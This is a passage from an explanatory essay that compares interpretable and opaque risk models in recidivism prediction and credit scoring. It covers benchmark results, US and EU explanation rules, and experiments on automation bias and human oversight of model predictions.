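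A defendant who finds a mistake in those facts may still be unable to show that it affected the score. In 2016 a New York parole board denied parole to Glenn Rodríguez, who had a strong record of rehabilitation but a high COMPAS score. He discovered that an official had answered one question on his form incorrectly. Because the weights were secret, he could not show whether that answer had raised his score, or by how much. With the PSA, a lawyer could show the effect of such a mistake in a minute. If a clerk wrongly recorded a jail sentence for Tom, his total would go from 2 to 4 and his final score from 2 to 3, and his lawyer could show the judge which row caused the change. The lawyer would still have to persuade someone to correct the file.

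Secrecy also makes it hard to settle accusations against a score. In *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) reported for ProPublica that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Wang and colleagues reply that the journalists fitted their own model to the COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model, and wrongly concluded that it mattered in COMPAS. They add that even a model based only on age produces a similar racial gap in error rates. If Equivant had published the formula, anyone could have checked whether it included race, though people would still have disagreed about whether unequal error rates are acceptable.

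### What readable models cost in accuracy

Wang and colleagues carried out the most detailed comparison, using court records from Broward County and Kentucky. The Broward data covered 1,954 people for whom they could calculate both COMPAS and PSA scores, and the Kentucky data had 250,778 records. For each place they predicted six kinds of new offence (any, violent, drug, property, felony and misdemeanour) within six months and within two years. They chose six months as a rough stand-in for the wait before trial, which averages 109 days in Kentucky but can last for years. They divided the data into five parts and tested each model on every part in turn, after training it on the other four.

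Among the readable models, an explainable boosting machine has a chart for each fact, showing how much that fact adds to the predicted risk, and a few charts for pairs of facts. Additive stumps add a weight each time a fact passes a threshold, such as a third arrest. The table gives the AUC for predicting new offences within two years.

| Model | Any offence, Broward | Any offence, Kentucky | Violent, Broward | Violent, Kentucky |
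|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.655 | 0.759 | 0.676 | 0.784 |
| Random forest | 0.658 | 0.753 | 0.671 | 0.777 |
| Logistic regression, many factors | 0.670 | 0.745 | 0.675 | 0.768 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.664 | 0.751 | 0.673 | 0.777 |
| Additive stumps | 0.651 | 0.748 | 0.665 | 0.770 |
| Single decision tree | 0.613 | 0.746 | 0.613 | 0.763 |
| RiskSLIM point table | 0.624 | 0.708 | 0.655 | 0.744 |
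| PSA | 0.605 | 0.711 | 0.649 | 0.743 |
| COMPAS | 0.631 | – | – | – |

Wang and colleagues conclude that opaque models have no significant advantage. In Broward, the best readable and best opaque models performed similarly on every task, and the readable one sometimes did better. In Kentucky, the boosted trees came first on all twelve tasks, but their AUC was only 0.004 to 0.015 higher than that of the best readable model. Wang and colleagues treat these gaps as smaller than the uncertainty. That seems too generous to the readable models, because the Kentucky results varied by only about 0.003 or 0.004 from one part of the data to another. The boosted trees' lead for any offence is therefore probably real, but it is tiny, since an AUC advantage of 0.008 means ranking fewer than one extra pair of people correctly in every hundred.

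The winning models can still be hard to read. A person can inspect the explainable boosting machine's charts one at a time but would struggle to work through the whole calculation, because the model can use every fact in the data. The additive stumps for Kentucky have 28 thresholds and weights such as 0.3489. The RiskSLIM table is the one a judge could use without a calculator, but in Kentucky it ranked about five fewer pairs in a hundred correctly than the boosted trees did. One likely reason is that it has only four possible totals, so it can't rank two people with the same total. Kentucky's existing PSA uses seven facts, but its AUC for predicting any offence was only 0.003 higher than the RiskSLIM table's.

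The short table had one advantage over the explainable boosting machine. For violent offences in Kentucky, the table's risk estimates rose steadily with the score and meant roughly the same thing for Black and white defendants, while the boosting machine's estimates were irregular for both groups.

Moving a model from one place to another worsened its predictions more than making it readable did. In Broward, boosted trees trained in Kentucky had an AUC of 0.617, compared with 0.659 for those trained locally. In Kentucky, boosted trees trained in Broward scored 0.689, compared with 0.757 for local ones. Simple models also did worse when moved. A decision tree trained in Broward scored 0.626 in Kentucky, compared with 0.746 for a local one. Reoffending peaked between 18 and 29 in Broward but in the early to mid-30s in Kentucky, so a rule that treats youth as a risk factor works less well in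 Kentucky. The two datasets also define a new offence differently, which may account for part of the drop. Still, a county with an imported score would probably gain more from refitting it to local records than from replacing it with an opaque model.

### Why many models can be about equally accurate

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, give the usual definition of the set of equally good models, or Rashomon set. It contains the model with the lowest error on the data and every model of the same general type whose error is within a small tolerance of that, such as one percentage point.

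The set is large for reoffending, mostly because the outcome depends on things that no file contains, such as whether someone finds a job or falls out with a friend. Suppose 40% of people with a certain record reoffend and nothing in the data separates them from the other 60%. Any sensible model, however complicated, predicts "no" for the whole group and is wrong 40% of the time. The facts in a criminal record also overlap. Someone with many arrests usually has several convictions and has often been to jail, so models that use different facts can do almost equally well. And a sample of fewer than 2,000 people, as in Broward, is too small to show which of several similarly accurate models is best.

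These findings don't hold everywhere. If the inputs almost determine the outcome, a model that misses part of the pattern makes avoidable errors. Large datasets can reveal small patterns that a short table can't include, which may be why the boosted trees always performed best in Kentucky but not in Broward. Images and free text are harder still, because a single pixel or word means little by itself. In *From Arraignment to Resolution*, Rosen and Culotta (2026) trained a neural network on court clerks' notes and case records to forecast what would happen at the next hearing. A point table can't use such notes until someone has extracted facts from them. They offer their model to outside observers who monitor courts, so a wrong forecast doesn't put anyone in jail. They didn't compare it with a readable model.

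Rudin, the best-known advocate of readable models, co-authored RiskSLIM, CORELS and the Florida and Kentucky study, so results from other teams are valuable. Singh and Castillo studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. They gathered records of 17,542 releases and built two models, a set of boosted trees and a whole-number point score made with an earlier method by Ustun and Rudin. They tested how well each model predicted which of 1,881 people released in 2019 would return to prison under a new sentence within five years. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of returners and the share of non-returners that a model gets right, so guessing scores 50%.

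| Model | Balanced accuracy | Returners missed | Non-returners wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi, as in use | 55.3% | 84.3% | 5.2% |
| Boosted trees | 70.7% | 12.1% | 46.6% |
| Point score | 70.0% | 17.0% | 43.0% |

These results considerably weaken an outside auditor's recommendation to replace RisCanvi with boosted trees. They also suggest that whole-number points aren't what made the Kentucky table inaccurate. The Catalan score could use 43 facts and give up to 100 points for a single fact, whereas the Kentucky table gave one point for each of three facts, all about arrests.

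RisCanvi is itself a logistic regression, so its poor result isn't the failure of an opaque model. Singh and Castillo had 17 times as much data as RisCanvi's makers, which probably matters more than the form of the model. Both replacements also flag far more people who would have stayed out of prison, which is a serious drawback if a flag delays parole.

Equally good models can disagree about the same person. Singh and Castillo collected 78 point scores with similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups. On average, any two scores agreed on 91% of prisoners, but for about three prisoners in ten, at least one of the 78 disagreed with the others. Those prisoners could read every line of the score and still fairly ask why the prison chose it. Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest risk that any of the models assigns. This reduced wrongful flags to 27.8% and kept balanced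 accuracy at 70.6%, but it missed 31.1% of the people who returned.

### A complex model for bail decisions

The best evidence for using a complex model in court comes from Kleinberg and colleagues' bail study, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They trained boosted trees on New York City arrests from a dataset of about 758,000 cases to predict who would fail to appear in court. According to a US Bureau of Justice Assistance digest of the study, this was the only risk judges there could legally consider in non-felony cases.

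They then simulated what would have happened if the model had chosen whom to jail. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that crime (here mainly missed court dates) could fall by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the city could jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) attributes much of the difference to judges who give too much weight to the current charge and too little to the person's record. It adds that Black and Hispanic defendants, who make up nearly 90% of those in jail, would benefit most. The study itself found that every category of crime, including violent crime, could fall and that racial disparities could fall at the same time.

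These are estimates, because nobody knows what the people in jail would have done if a judge had released them. The study assumed that they would have behaved like released defendants with similar predicted risks. It checked this by using differences in leniency between judges who saw similar defendants. It took the people whom lenient judges had released and used the model to choose which of them to jail, until it had selected as many as a strict judge would have jailed. This check works only for defendants whom somebody released. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) stresses that, for the rest, researchers can compare a model only with the judge's decision, not with what the defendant would have done. The simulation also assumes that judges would follow the model.

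The economist Ashesh Rambachan makes a more modest claim in a later analysis of the New York data. He looked for decisions that neither a judge's own priorities nor information missing from the data could explain. He estimates that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting risk, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

The bail study compared a complex model only with judges, so it can't show how much of the gain a court would lose by using a point table instead. Some of the gain seems to come from consistency alone. *Man and machine* notes that a model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions did better than they did, presumably because it applied their general approach without the variation from case to case. A point table is just as consistent. *Compounding Injustice* cites a 2017 paper by Jung and colleagues, who argued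 that simple rules could greatly improve bail decisions. They chose a few factors, fitted a regression and rounded the weights.

Complex models do not necessarily predict better than people, either. *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (2018) cites an experiment by Dressel and Farid in which COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no experience of criminal justice. A court that wants the reduction in jailing from the bail study would need to run a good point table through the same simulation. If the table kept, say, 380 of those 419 people out of jail, the other 39 would lose weeks to jail so that defendants could have a score they can check.

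### How a simple rule can be unfair

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a more complex rule can be both more accurate and more equitable than a simple one. For example, suppose a court can release 20 more people from among 80 candidates, who all have one past conviction. Wherever they live, candidates who have completed drug treatment return to court 80% of the time, and the others 40%. Thirty candidates live in a richer district, and 20 of them have completed treatment. The other 50 live in a poorer district with fewer clinics, and only 20 of them have completed it.

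| How the court chooses 20 people | Average number from the poorer district | Share who return to court |
|---|---|---|
| At random, ignoring treatment | 12.5 | 60% |
| At random among those who completed treatment | 10 | 80% |
| Those from the poorer district who completed treatment | 20 | 80% |

The simple rule in the first row wastes information, and it hurts people from the poorer district who completed treatment and have no way to show it. The rule in the third row is better in both respects, as expected from the proof, but it achieves this by using the person's district as well as the treatment record. If the court adds only the treatment record, as in the second row, more people return to court but fewer of those released come from the poorer district. Kleinberg and Mullainathan allow their better rule to use group membership, which they note is often legal when the group is something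 like a disadvantaged area, but a court could hardly use race this way.

Their second result may be more worrying for a court that prefers short tables. On average, candidates from the richer district return 67% of the time and those from the poorer district 56%. A court that ignores treatment could therefore improve its predictions by counting the poorer district against people. Once the court knows who completed treatment, also knowing the district doesn't improve its predictions.

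The proof covers rules that drop facts or sort people with a short decision tree. This includes the Kentucky table, which looks only at arrests, but strictly speaking not the Broward table, because it groups together people who reach the same total in different ways. Even where the proof applies, a computer may not find the better rule. In the Catalan test, the boosted trees' rate of wrongful flags differed between groups by up to 11.4 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the point score. On the training data, however, the point score had the larger gap, so a prison shouldn't count on that advantage lasting.

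With a readable table, staff can at least easily see when a fact is missing and add it. Wang and colleagues suggest that a court could subtract three points for drug treatment, to offset four points for past drug arrests. In the example, this would move the court from the first row of the table to the second, so more of the people it released would return for trial, and fewer of them would be from the poorer district.

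## Readable and opaque models in credit decisions

Statistical credit scoring dates back to at least 1941. By the 1990s most lenders had settled on logistic regression, and according to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), nothing has displaced it in regulated retail lending. Lenders have a stronger financial reason than courts to want a more accurate model, because they lose money when a borrower defaults. They also often have to explain refusals to applicants, which is easier with a readable model.

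### How a scorecard works

A scorecard is a logistic regression in the form of a points table. Our lender's might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Missed payments in the past two years | none 50, one 30, two or more 10 |
| Share of credit card limits in use | under 30%: 40, 30% to 70%: 25, over 70%: 5 |
| Debts compared with yearly income | under 20%: 35, 20% to 40%: 25, over 40%: 10 |
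| Time in current job | five years or more 30, one to five years 20, less than one year 12 |

The lender chooses the scale. Here, a total of 100 means that four borrowers repay for every one who defaults, and every extra 20 points doubles those odds:

*odds of repayment = 4 × 2^((total − 100) / 20)*

*chance of default = 1 / (1 + odds of repayment)*

Ana, an invented applicant, has missed one payment, uses 80% of her card limits, owes 30% of her yearly income and has been in her job for two years. She gets 30 + 5 + 25 + 20 = 80 points. Her odds of repayment are 2 to 1, so her chance of default is 33%. The lender approves people with at least 120 points, which corresponds to an 11% chance of default, so it refuses her.

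The points are calculated from data on past loans. Suppose 60% of the borrowers who repaid had no missed payments, compared with 30% of those who defaulted. The ratio is 2, and its natural logarithm, 0.69, is called the weight of evidence for the answer "no missed payments". The regression multiplies this by a weight that applies to every answer about the same fact. That weight is often less than 1 because other facts carry some of the same information. If it is 1, an answer with a ratio of 2 earns 20 points more than an answer equally common among repayers and defaulters.

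### Choosing the reasons for a refusal

In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to give most consumers they refuse the main reasons for the refusal, or to tell them they can ask for those reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the federal agency responsible for the rule. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender can't just write that someone "failed to achieve a qualifying score".

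The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, describes two ways to choose reasons from a scorecard. The lender can find the facts on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below all applicants. For Ana, the two comparisons might look like this:

| Fact | Ana | Average of those who just passed | Ana's shortfall | Average of all applicants | Ana's shortfall |
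|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 30 | 42 | 12 | 38 | 8 |
| Card limits in use | 5 | 30 | 25 | 24 | 19 |
| Debts | 25 | 28 | 3 | 27 | 2 |
| Time in job | 20 | 21 | 1 | 23 | 3 |

Both methods rank card use first and missed payments second, but the third reason is the applicant's debts under the first method and her time in the job under the second. So even with a fully readable model, the lender has to choose a comparison group to determine which reasons the letter should list, and the rule allows either group.

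The letter may also be less useful to Ana than the scorecard. The lender does not have to explain how or why a fact counted against her, so it could write only "share of card limits in use". She might pay her cards down to under 30% of their limits, apply again, and still fail with 115 points. If she also reduced her debts to under 20% of her income, she would have 125 points and pass.

### Additive models

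Our scorecard gives 25 points to someone who uses 70% of their card limits and only 5 to someone who uses 71%. An additive model replaces these few steps with a detailed curve for each fact:

*log-odds of default = starting value + curve for card use + curve for debts + curve for time in job + …*

The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. To find someone's risk, a person reads one value from each curve, adds the values and converts the total from log-odds to a probability.

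An explainable boosting machine learns these curves from data. It starts by predicting the average risk for everyone. It then fits a very small decision tree to the remaining errors using only one fact, such as card use, and adds a small fraction of that tree's correction to the prediction. It does the same with each of the other facts in turn and repeats the cycle many times. Adding up all the trees for card use gives the curve for card use. The program can then add charts for a few pairs of facts, for example to show whether high card use is more worrying in someone with a new job.

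The lender can inspect the curves and correct them. If the estimated risk falls sharply for people with exactly three missed payments, the cause is probably a quirk in the data, and an analyst can smooth the curve before it affects anyone. The lender can also choose reasons for a refusal much as it does with a scorecard, because each curve contributes separately to the total. Charts for pairs of facts are harder to handle because the lender has to decide how to describe a contribution that depends on both.

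Penalised logistic tree regression is another compromise. It takes useful rules from decision trees, such as "high card use and less than a year in the job", and adds them to a logistic regression as extra terms.

### Boosted trees and pretrained models

Ordinary boosted trees also correct earlier errors step by step, but each tree can use several facts at once. The effect of Ana's card use may therefore depend on her debts, her job and the age of her oldest account. A model with 500 trees, each sorting people into 64 groups, has 32,000 group values. A person could find Ana's group in each tree and add the 500 values, but would learn little about why her score was high.

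Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a neural network of the same name, trained only on artificial tables so that it learned general ways of predicting one column from the others. A lender gives the network a table of past loans and their outcomes, along with the new applications, and gets predictions without training its own model.

The network first turns each row of the table into a list of numbers summarising the borrower. It then compares each new applicant with the past borrowers and gives every past borrower a weight. The predicted chance of default is the weighted share of past borrowers who defaulted. If there were only three past borrowers, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the second had defaulted, the prediction would be 30%. In practice, the program averages several such predictions from different versions of the table.

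This resembles a loan officer recalling similar customers, except that the network computes similarity using about 53 million learned numbers. The prediction for Ana also depends on every past loan in the table, so an auditor would need the exact table and the exact version of the network to reproduce it. The free licence covers only research and internal evaluation, so a bank using the model for real loans would depend on the supplier's terms.

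### How much accuracy the opaque models add

The most useful comparison is in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested 33 methods on 14 loan datasets of 1,000 to 532,428 records each. As in the Kentucky study, they tested every method on each fifth of the data in turn. They tuned the conventional methods' settings but used the pretrained methods as supplied.

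They also ran two tests without tuning. In the first, they reduced nine large datasets to smaller samples. In the second, they removed more and more of the defaults from six large datasets, to imitate loans that rarely default. The table shows the average AUC in each test. TabICLv2 is another pretrained model, and CatBoost is a program for boosted trees.

| Model | All 14 datasets | 750 records | 30,000 records | 15% default rate | 0.25% default rate |
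|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 0.764 | 0.700 | 0.763 | 0.783 | 0.718 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.760 | 0.693 | 0.760 | 0.778 | 0.715 |
| CatBoost | 0.750 | 0.677 | 0.754 | 0.770 | 0.683 |
| Logistic regression | 0.715 | 0.673 | – | 0.716 | 0.689 |

TabPFN-3 beat logistic regression on all 14 datasets and CatBoost on 13. Its lead over CatBoost fell from 0.023 with 750 records to 0.009 with 30,000. This makes sense because TabPFN-3 has already learned from many artificial tables, so it needs fewer real loans. CatBoost was only slightly better than logistic regression on the small samples, so a lender with a new product and a few hundred past loans would gain little from boosted trees.

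CatBoost did worse than logistic regression when defaults were very rare, but these conditions were artificial. At a default rate of 0.25%, the smallest of the six datasets would have had only about 59 defaults left, or roughly 12 in each test part, so results for a single dataset could easily vary by chance. Tuning might also have helped CatBoost.

More complex models weren't always more accurate. The original TabPFN averaged 0.703 on the full benchmark, below logistic regression, and XGBoost, another boosted-tree program, averaged only 0.725. When Baesens and colleagues ranked TabPFN-3, CatBoost, a neural network and logistic regression on each dataset, a standard statistical test showed a significant difference between TabPFN-3 and the other three, but not between CatBoost and logistic regression, possibly because 14 datasets are too few. An earlier benchmark of 41 methods, cited in *Interpretable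 hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, found that combining models consistently improved AUC by 0.03 to 0.05.

The benchmark includes no additive models, so it compares opaque models with only the simplest readable ones. Even its logistic regression differs from a typical scorecard. Baesens and colleagues entered amounts such as income as single numbers, so the model could fit only a straight line to them, whereas a scorecard divides them into bands and can fit a curve. A good scorecard might therefore have done better than 0.715.

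It is still unclear how much of CatBoost's 0.035 lead over logistic regression an additive model would close. Baesens and colleagues cite several studies in which readable methods, including additive ones, often lost little accuracy. In the Kentucky reoffending data, the explainable boosting machine came within 0.008 of boosted trees. If credit data are similar, most of CatBoost's lead comes from curves that an additive model can also learn. A lender should check this on its own loans before adopting an opaque model.

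The benchmark also splits its data at random, so it doesn't test Hand's objection that the gains fade over time. Baesens and colleagues call for benchmarks that test models on loans made after the ones used for training.

### Ranking borrowers and predicting losses

Besides ranking its borrowers, a bank has to set interest rates and put money aside for losses, which requires predicted default probabilities that are right on average. TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults on all 14 datasets, by an average of 1.42 percentage points, while logistic regression was off by only 0.08 points. CatBoost predicted too many, by an average of 1.27 points.

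On 10,000 loans, an error of 1.42 percentage points means 142 more defaults than expected. If each default cost $5,000, the bank would lose $710,000 more than it had planned for.

The good result for logistic regression is expected because its usual fitting method makes the average prediction equal the actual default rate in the training data. The two will therefore also be close in a random test sample. A model could achieve the same by giving every borrower the average risk, but it would be useless for choosing between them. TabPFN-3 had a lower average squared error on individual predictions, at 0.125 compared with 0.144 for logistic regression.

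A bank can often correct a consistent bias with a second, much simpler model that converts the original scores into adjusted probabilities. But this model must also be fitted to past defaults, and Baesens and colleagues think researchers still need to test how well the correction works when defaults are few. The bias hardly matters to a lender that only wants to refuse the riskiest fifth of applicants, because that decision depends only on how applicants are ranked.

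### What a higher AUC is worth

Baesens and colleagues don't put a money value on these gains, but a rough calculation gives an idea of their size. Suppose our lender has 100,000 applicants, of whom 15% would default, and refuses the riskiest 20%. Assume also that the scores of repayers and defaulters follow bell curves of the same width. Each AUC then implies how many defaulters the lender would approve. The last column shows how many loans it could approve with the same share of defaults as under logistic regression.

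| Model | AUC | Defaults among 80,000 approved loans | Loans approved at the same share of defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.716 | 8,610 | 80,000 |
| CatBoost | 0.770 | 7,520 | 87,000 |
| TabPFN-3 | 0.783 | 7,240 | 88,200 |

Switching from logistic regression to CatBoost would avoid 1,090 defaults. Since the lender still approves 80,000 people, it would also lend to 1,090 more people who repay. That makes 2,180 fewer wrong decisions, which at the earlier figure of $200 each would save $436,000 a year. Switching to TabPFN-3 instead would save about $550,000.

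In the earlier cost comparison, the simple system saved $540,000 a year on systematic failures when losses were uncapped. CatBoost's extra accuracy would not quite make up for that, and TabPFN-3's would roughly match it. But $200 is low, since a default on a $10,000 loan could easily cost several thousand dollars. At that cost, the more accurate models would be well ahead.

These figures depend on the assumed bell curves. AUC also covers every cut-off, while the lender uses only one. A model might have a higher AUC because it ranks the worst applicants more accurately, which doesn't help a lender that would refuse all of them anyway. The lender would learn more by setting both models to approve the same number of past applicants and counting the defaults in each approved group.

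### What American law requires

Regulation B allows a lender to use an opaque model, but the lender must still give accurate reasons when it denies credit. The reasons must describe facts that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal reason, even if its connection with repayment seems odd. For example, if the age of an applicant's car lowered their score enough to matter, the lender has to say so. The CFPB thinks that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

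The CFPB had applied these rules directly to complex models in two circulars. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the 2022 circular required lenders to give specific principal reasons even when they used AI in their decisions. In the second, the CFPB (2023) wrote that lenders can't rely on its sample checklist of reasons if the listed reasons don't accurately describe why they refused someone. The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*), but lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons because the regulation itself requires them.

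The CFPB changed other parts of Regulation B in April 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The most important change for scoring models, which took effect in July 2026, removes the test for disparate impact, under which a lender could break the rule with a policy that looked neutral but harmed one group more than others. Lenders therefore have less reason under Regulation B to look for such disparities in an opaque model.

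The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies, replaced guidance from 2011. It treats complexity as one source of risk and calls for closer checks on models that are complex or important to the bank, but it doesn't require readable models. When a model's theory is hard to evaluate, the guidance says banks could use measures of interpretability or compare the model with others. A bank that urgently needs a model before finishing these checks could limit the model's use or monitor it more closely.

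The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors won't criticise a bank just for not following it, but they can still act against unsafe practices. It excludes generative AI and AI agents but covers other kinds of AI, probably including models like TabPFN-3 that only produce predictions. It also applies to models from outside suppliers, even if the supplier keeps the code secret. Banks should consider weaknesses that several of their own models share, but Baesens and colleagues warn that a weakness in a pretrained model could affect many banks at once. A mistake in one lender's own scorecard would affect only that lender's customers.

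### What European law requires

The main European ruling came from a case in which an Austrian phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The refusal surprised her because her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). She asked for an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

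In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled that a customer had a right to an explanation of her automated credit assessment. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

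The court also held that handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because it isn't a concise and intelligible explanation. A lender therefore doesn't need a readable model to meet the standard, and having one isn't always enough. If a lender sent Ana a scorecard with 40 facts and no comment, it would probably fall short. It would come much closer by telling her that she would have passed with card use under 30% and debts under 20% of her income.

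The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Makers must design these systems so that lenders can interpret the results and a person can oversee the systems. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. None of these rules requires a readable model. An amendment, reported in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), postponed the high-risk duties for credit scoring to 2 December 2027. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling already applies because it interprets the GDPR.

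### Whether explanations of opaque models are good enough

None of these laws bans opaque models, so a lender can use one if it can explain the results accurately. Simple measures of which facts matter most are not enough. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) points out that common measures for boosted trees don't show whether a higher value makes default more or less likely.

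Many lenders and researchers use SHAP, which divides a prediction among the facts behind it. Suppose a model gives a typical applicant a 10% chance of default. A missed payment or high card use alone raises it to 15%, but together they raise it to 40%. SHAP adds the facts in every possible order and averages what each one adds. Here, whichever fact comes first adds 5 points and the other adds 25, so each is assigned 15 of the 30-point increase.

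This avoids part of Rudin's objection to explanations that only approximate a model, because the contributions add up exactly to the prediction. The contributions can still mislead. An applicant who reads that card use added 15 percentage points to her risk might expect paying off her cards to reduce it from 40% to 25%, but the model would then predict a 15% risk.

This may not matter much for an American refusal letter, which only has to name the main facts, because both facts were important and both would appear. It is less clear whether SHAP satisfies the CFPB's commentary, which allows other methods if their results are substantially similar to those of the two scorecard methods. Those methods compare the applicant's points for each fact with an average. Boosted trees have no fixed points for each fact, so the lender would have to use SHAP values instead and defend that choice.

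The reasons may also depend on chance. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) describes a way to test this by training 100 boosted-tree models of credit card default with the same settings but different random seeds (the numbers that control the random steps in training). A lender could do the same and compare each model's reasons for the same applicant's score. If Ana's main reason changed between models while her score stayed about the same, the letter might accurately describe the model the lender happened to use but would be poor advice on how to get a loan. With TabPFN-3, the lender would also need to check whether the reasons change when it updates the table of past loans.

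The European court's suggestion is easier to follow with an opaque model. The lender can change Ana's card use in the file, run the real model again and see whether she passes. The answer is exact for that model, even if nobody understands the calculation. But it doesn't show whether the model's treatment of her was justified, and it may be out of date by the time she has paid off her cards. The same test can catch bad explanations. If changing the supposed main reason hardly affects the scores of many refused applicants, the lender shouldn't give that reason in their letters.

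An additive model would avoid much of this work and may be only slightly less accurate. If its AUC were 0.01 lower than CatBoost's, then by the earlier calculation the lender would have about 200 more defaults among 80,000 loans and make about 200 fewer loans to people who would repay. At $200 for each wrong decision, it would lose about $80,000 a year. The lender could compare that loss with the cost of producing, testing and defending explanations for the opaque model.

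## Whether people oversee readable models better

Supporters of readable models often expect the people who use these models to catch the models' mistakes. Suppose our lender's scorecard gives an applicant named Ben 110 points when he needs 120, because the bank lost one of his payments and his file lists it as missed. To correct this, a loan officer has to notice that something in the file is odd, understand that the missed payment took 20 points off Ben's score, judge that he should pass, and override the refusal.

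A readable scorecard mainly helps her with the second step, understanding. If she manages each of the four steps 80% of the time, she catches 41% of such mistakes. If the scorecard makes the second step certain, she catches 51%. But if its details also distract her, so that she notices only 60% of the odd files, she catches 38%, fewer than without the scorecard. These numbers are hypothetical, but experiments have found this kind of distraction.

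### Noticing a bad prediction

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 online workers estimated the prices of New York apartments, most with help from a model. Some people saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its predictions. Some versions of the model used only the number of bathrooms and the square footage, and others used eight facts.

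The formula helped people understand the model. Those who saw the two-fact version were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed it no more closely than other people followed an opaque model that used eight facts, even though on ordinary apartments people would have done better, on average, by copying the model.

To test whether people noticed mistakes, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. The last column of the table gives the chance that a randomly chosen person who saw only the prediction moved further away from it than a randomly chosen person who saw the formula. A figure of 50% means the formula made no difference. The percentages are rough conversions of the study's test statistics, assuming people's estimates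 follow bell curves.

| Experiment | People | Set-up | Chance that the person without the formula moved further |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | 55% |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical American levels | 60% |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimate before seeing the model | 50% |
| 4, no warning | 397 | New York prices, two-fact model only | 60% |
| 4, with warning | 403 | The same, with a note that the apartment was unusual | 50% |

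In three of the four experiments, people who could see how the model worked were worse at correcting its large error. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula gave people too many numbers to look at, so they overlooked the strange layout. The warning in the fourth experiment removed the gap, which fits this explanation. The gap was also absent when people wrote down their own estimates first, but the reason is less certain because that experiment changed which earlier figures they had in front of them.

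These effects are small and come from online workers whose pay didn't depend on their answers. A loan officer who has read thousands of files may be harder to distract. A lender could still cheaply copy both remedies by asking officers for their own view before showing them the points and by flagging unusual files.

### Explanations that persuade

Explanations of an opaque model have a similar weakness. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), about 100 online workers per condition judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered questions from the American law school admission test. They saw a language model's suggested answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation, such as the phrases that supported the answer. Workers earned a bonus for accuracy, and on the reviews they couldn't get the largest bonuses by just copying the model.

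On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time, so the explanation brought no further gain.

The average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law questions, an explanation of the model's answer made people agree with it more often, whether or not it was right, so their accuracy rose when the model was right and fell when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could spot the model's mistakes there without help.

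The researchers also tried showing people the case for the second-best answer whenever the model was unsure. People then followed doubtful advice less often, but their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve, possibly because someone who distrusts an answer still has to find a better one. Using phrases picked out by a person rather than by the computer didn't significantly help either. Improving the explanations may therefore not be enough to help people judge when the model is wrong.

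### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system and check less carefully. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two forms: people may fail to act because the system gave no alert, or follow wrong advice when other evidence contradicts it. Police in London thought that matches from a live facial recognition system were right three times as often as they were. Studies that Green reviews found that training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

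If people relax because a system is good, a worse system might keep them alert, as Athey and colleagues' effort model predicts. Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* with 181 professional recruiters. Each read 44 job applications and decided which candidates were good enough at mathematics to interview. The candidates' details came from an international survey that had tested their mathematics, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. He randomly assigned recruiters to work alone or with one of three AI systems, and told those with a system how accurate it was. The results cover the last 32 applications and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

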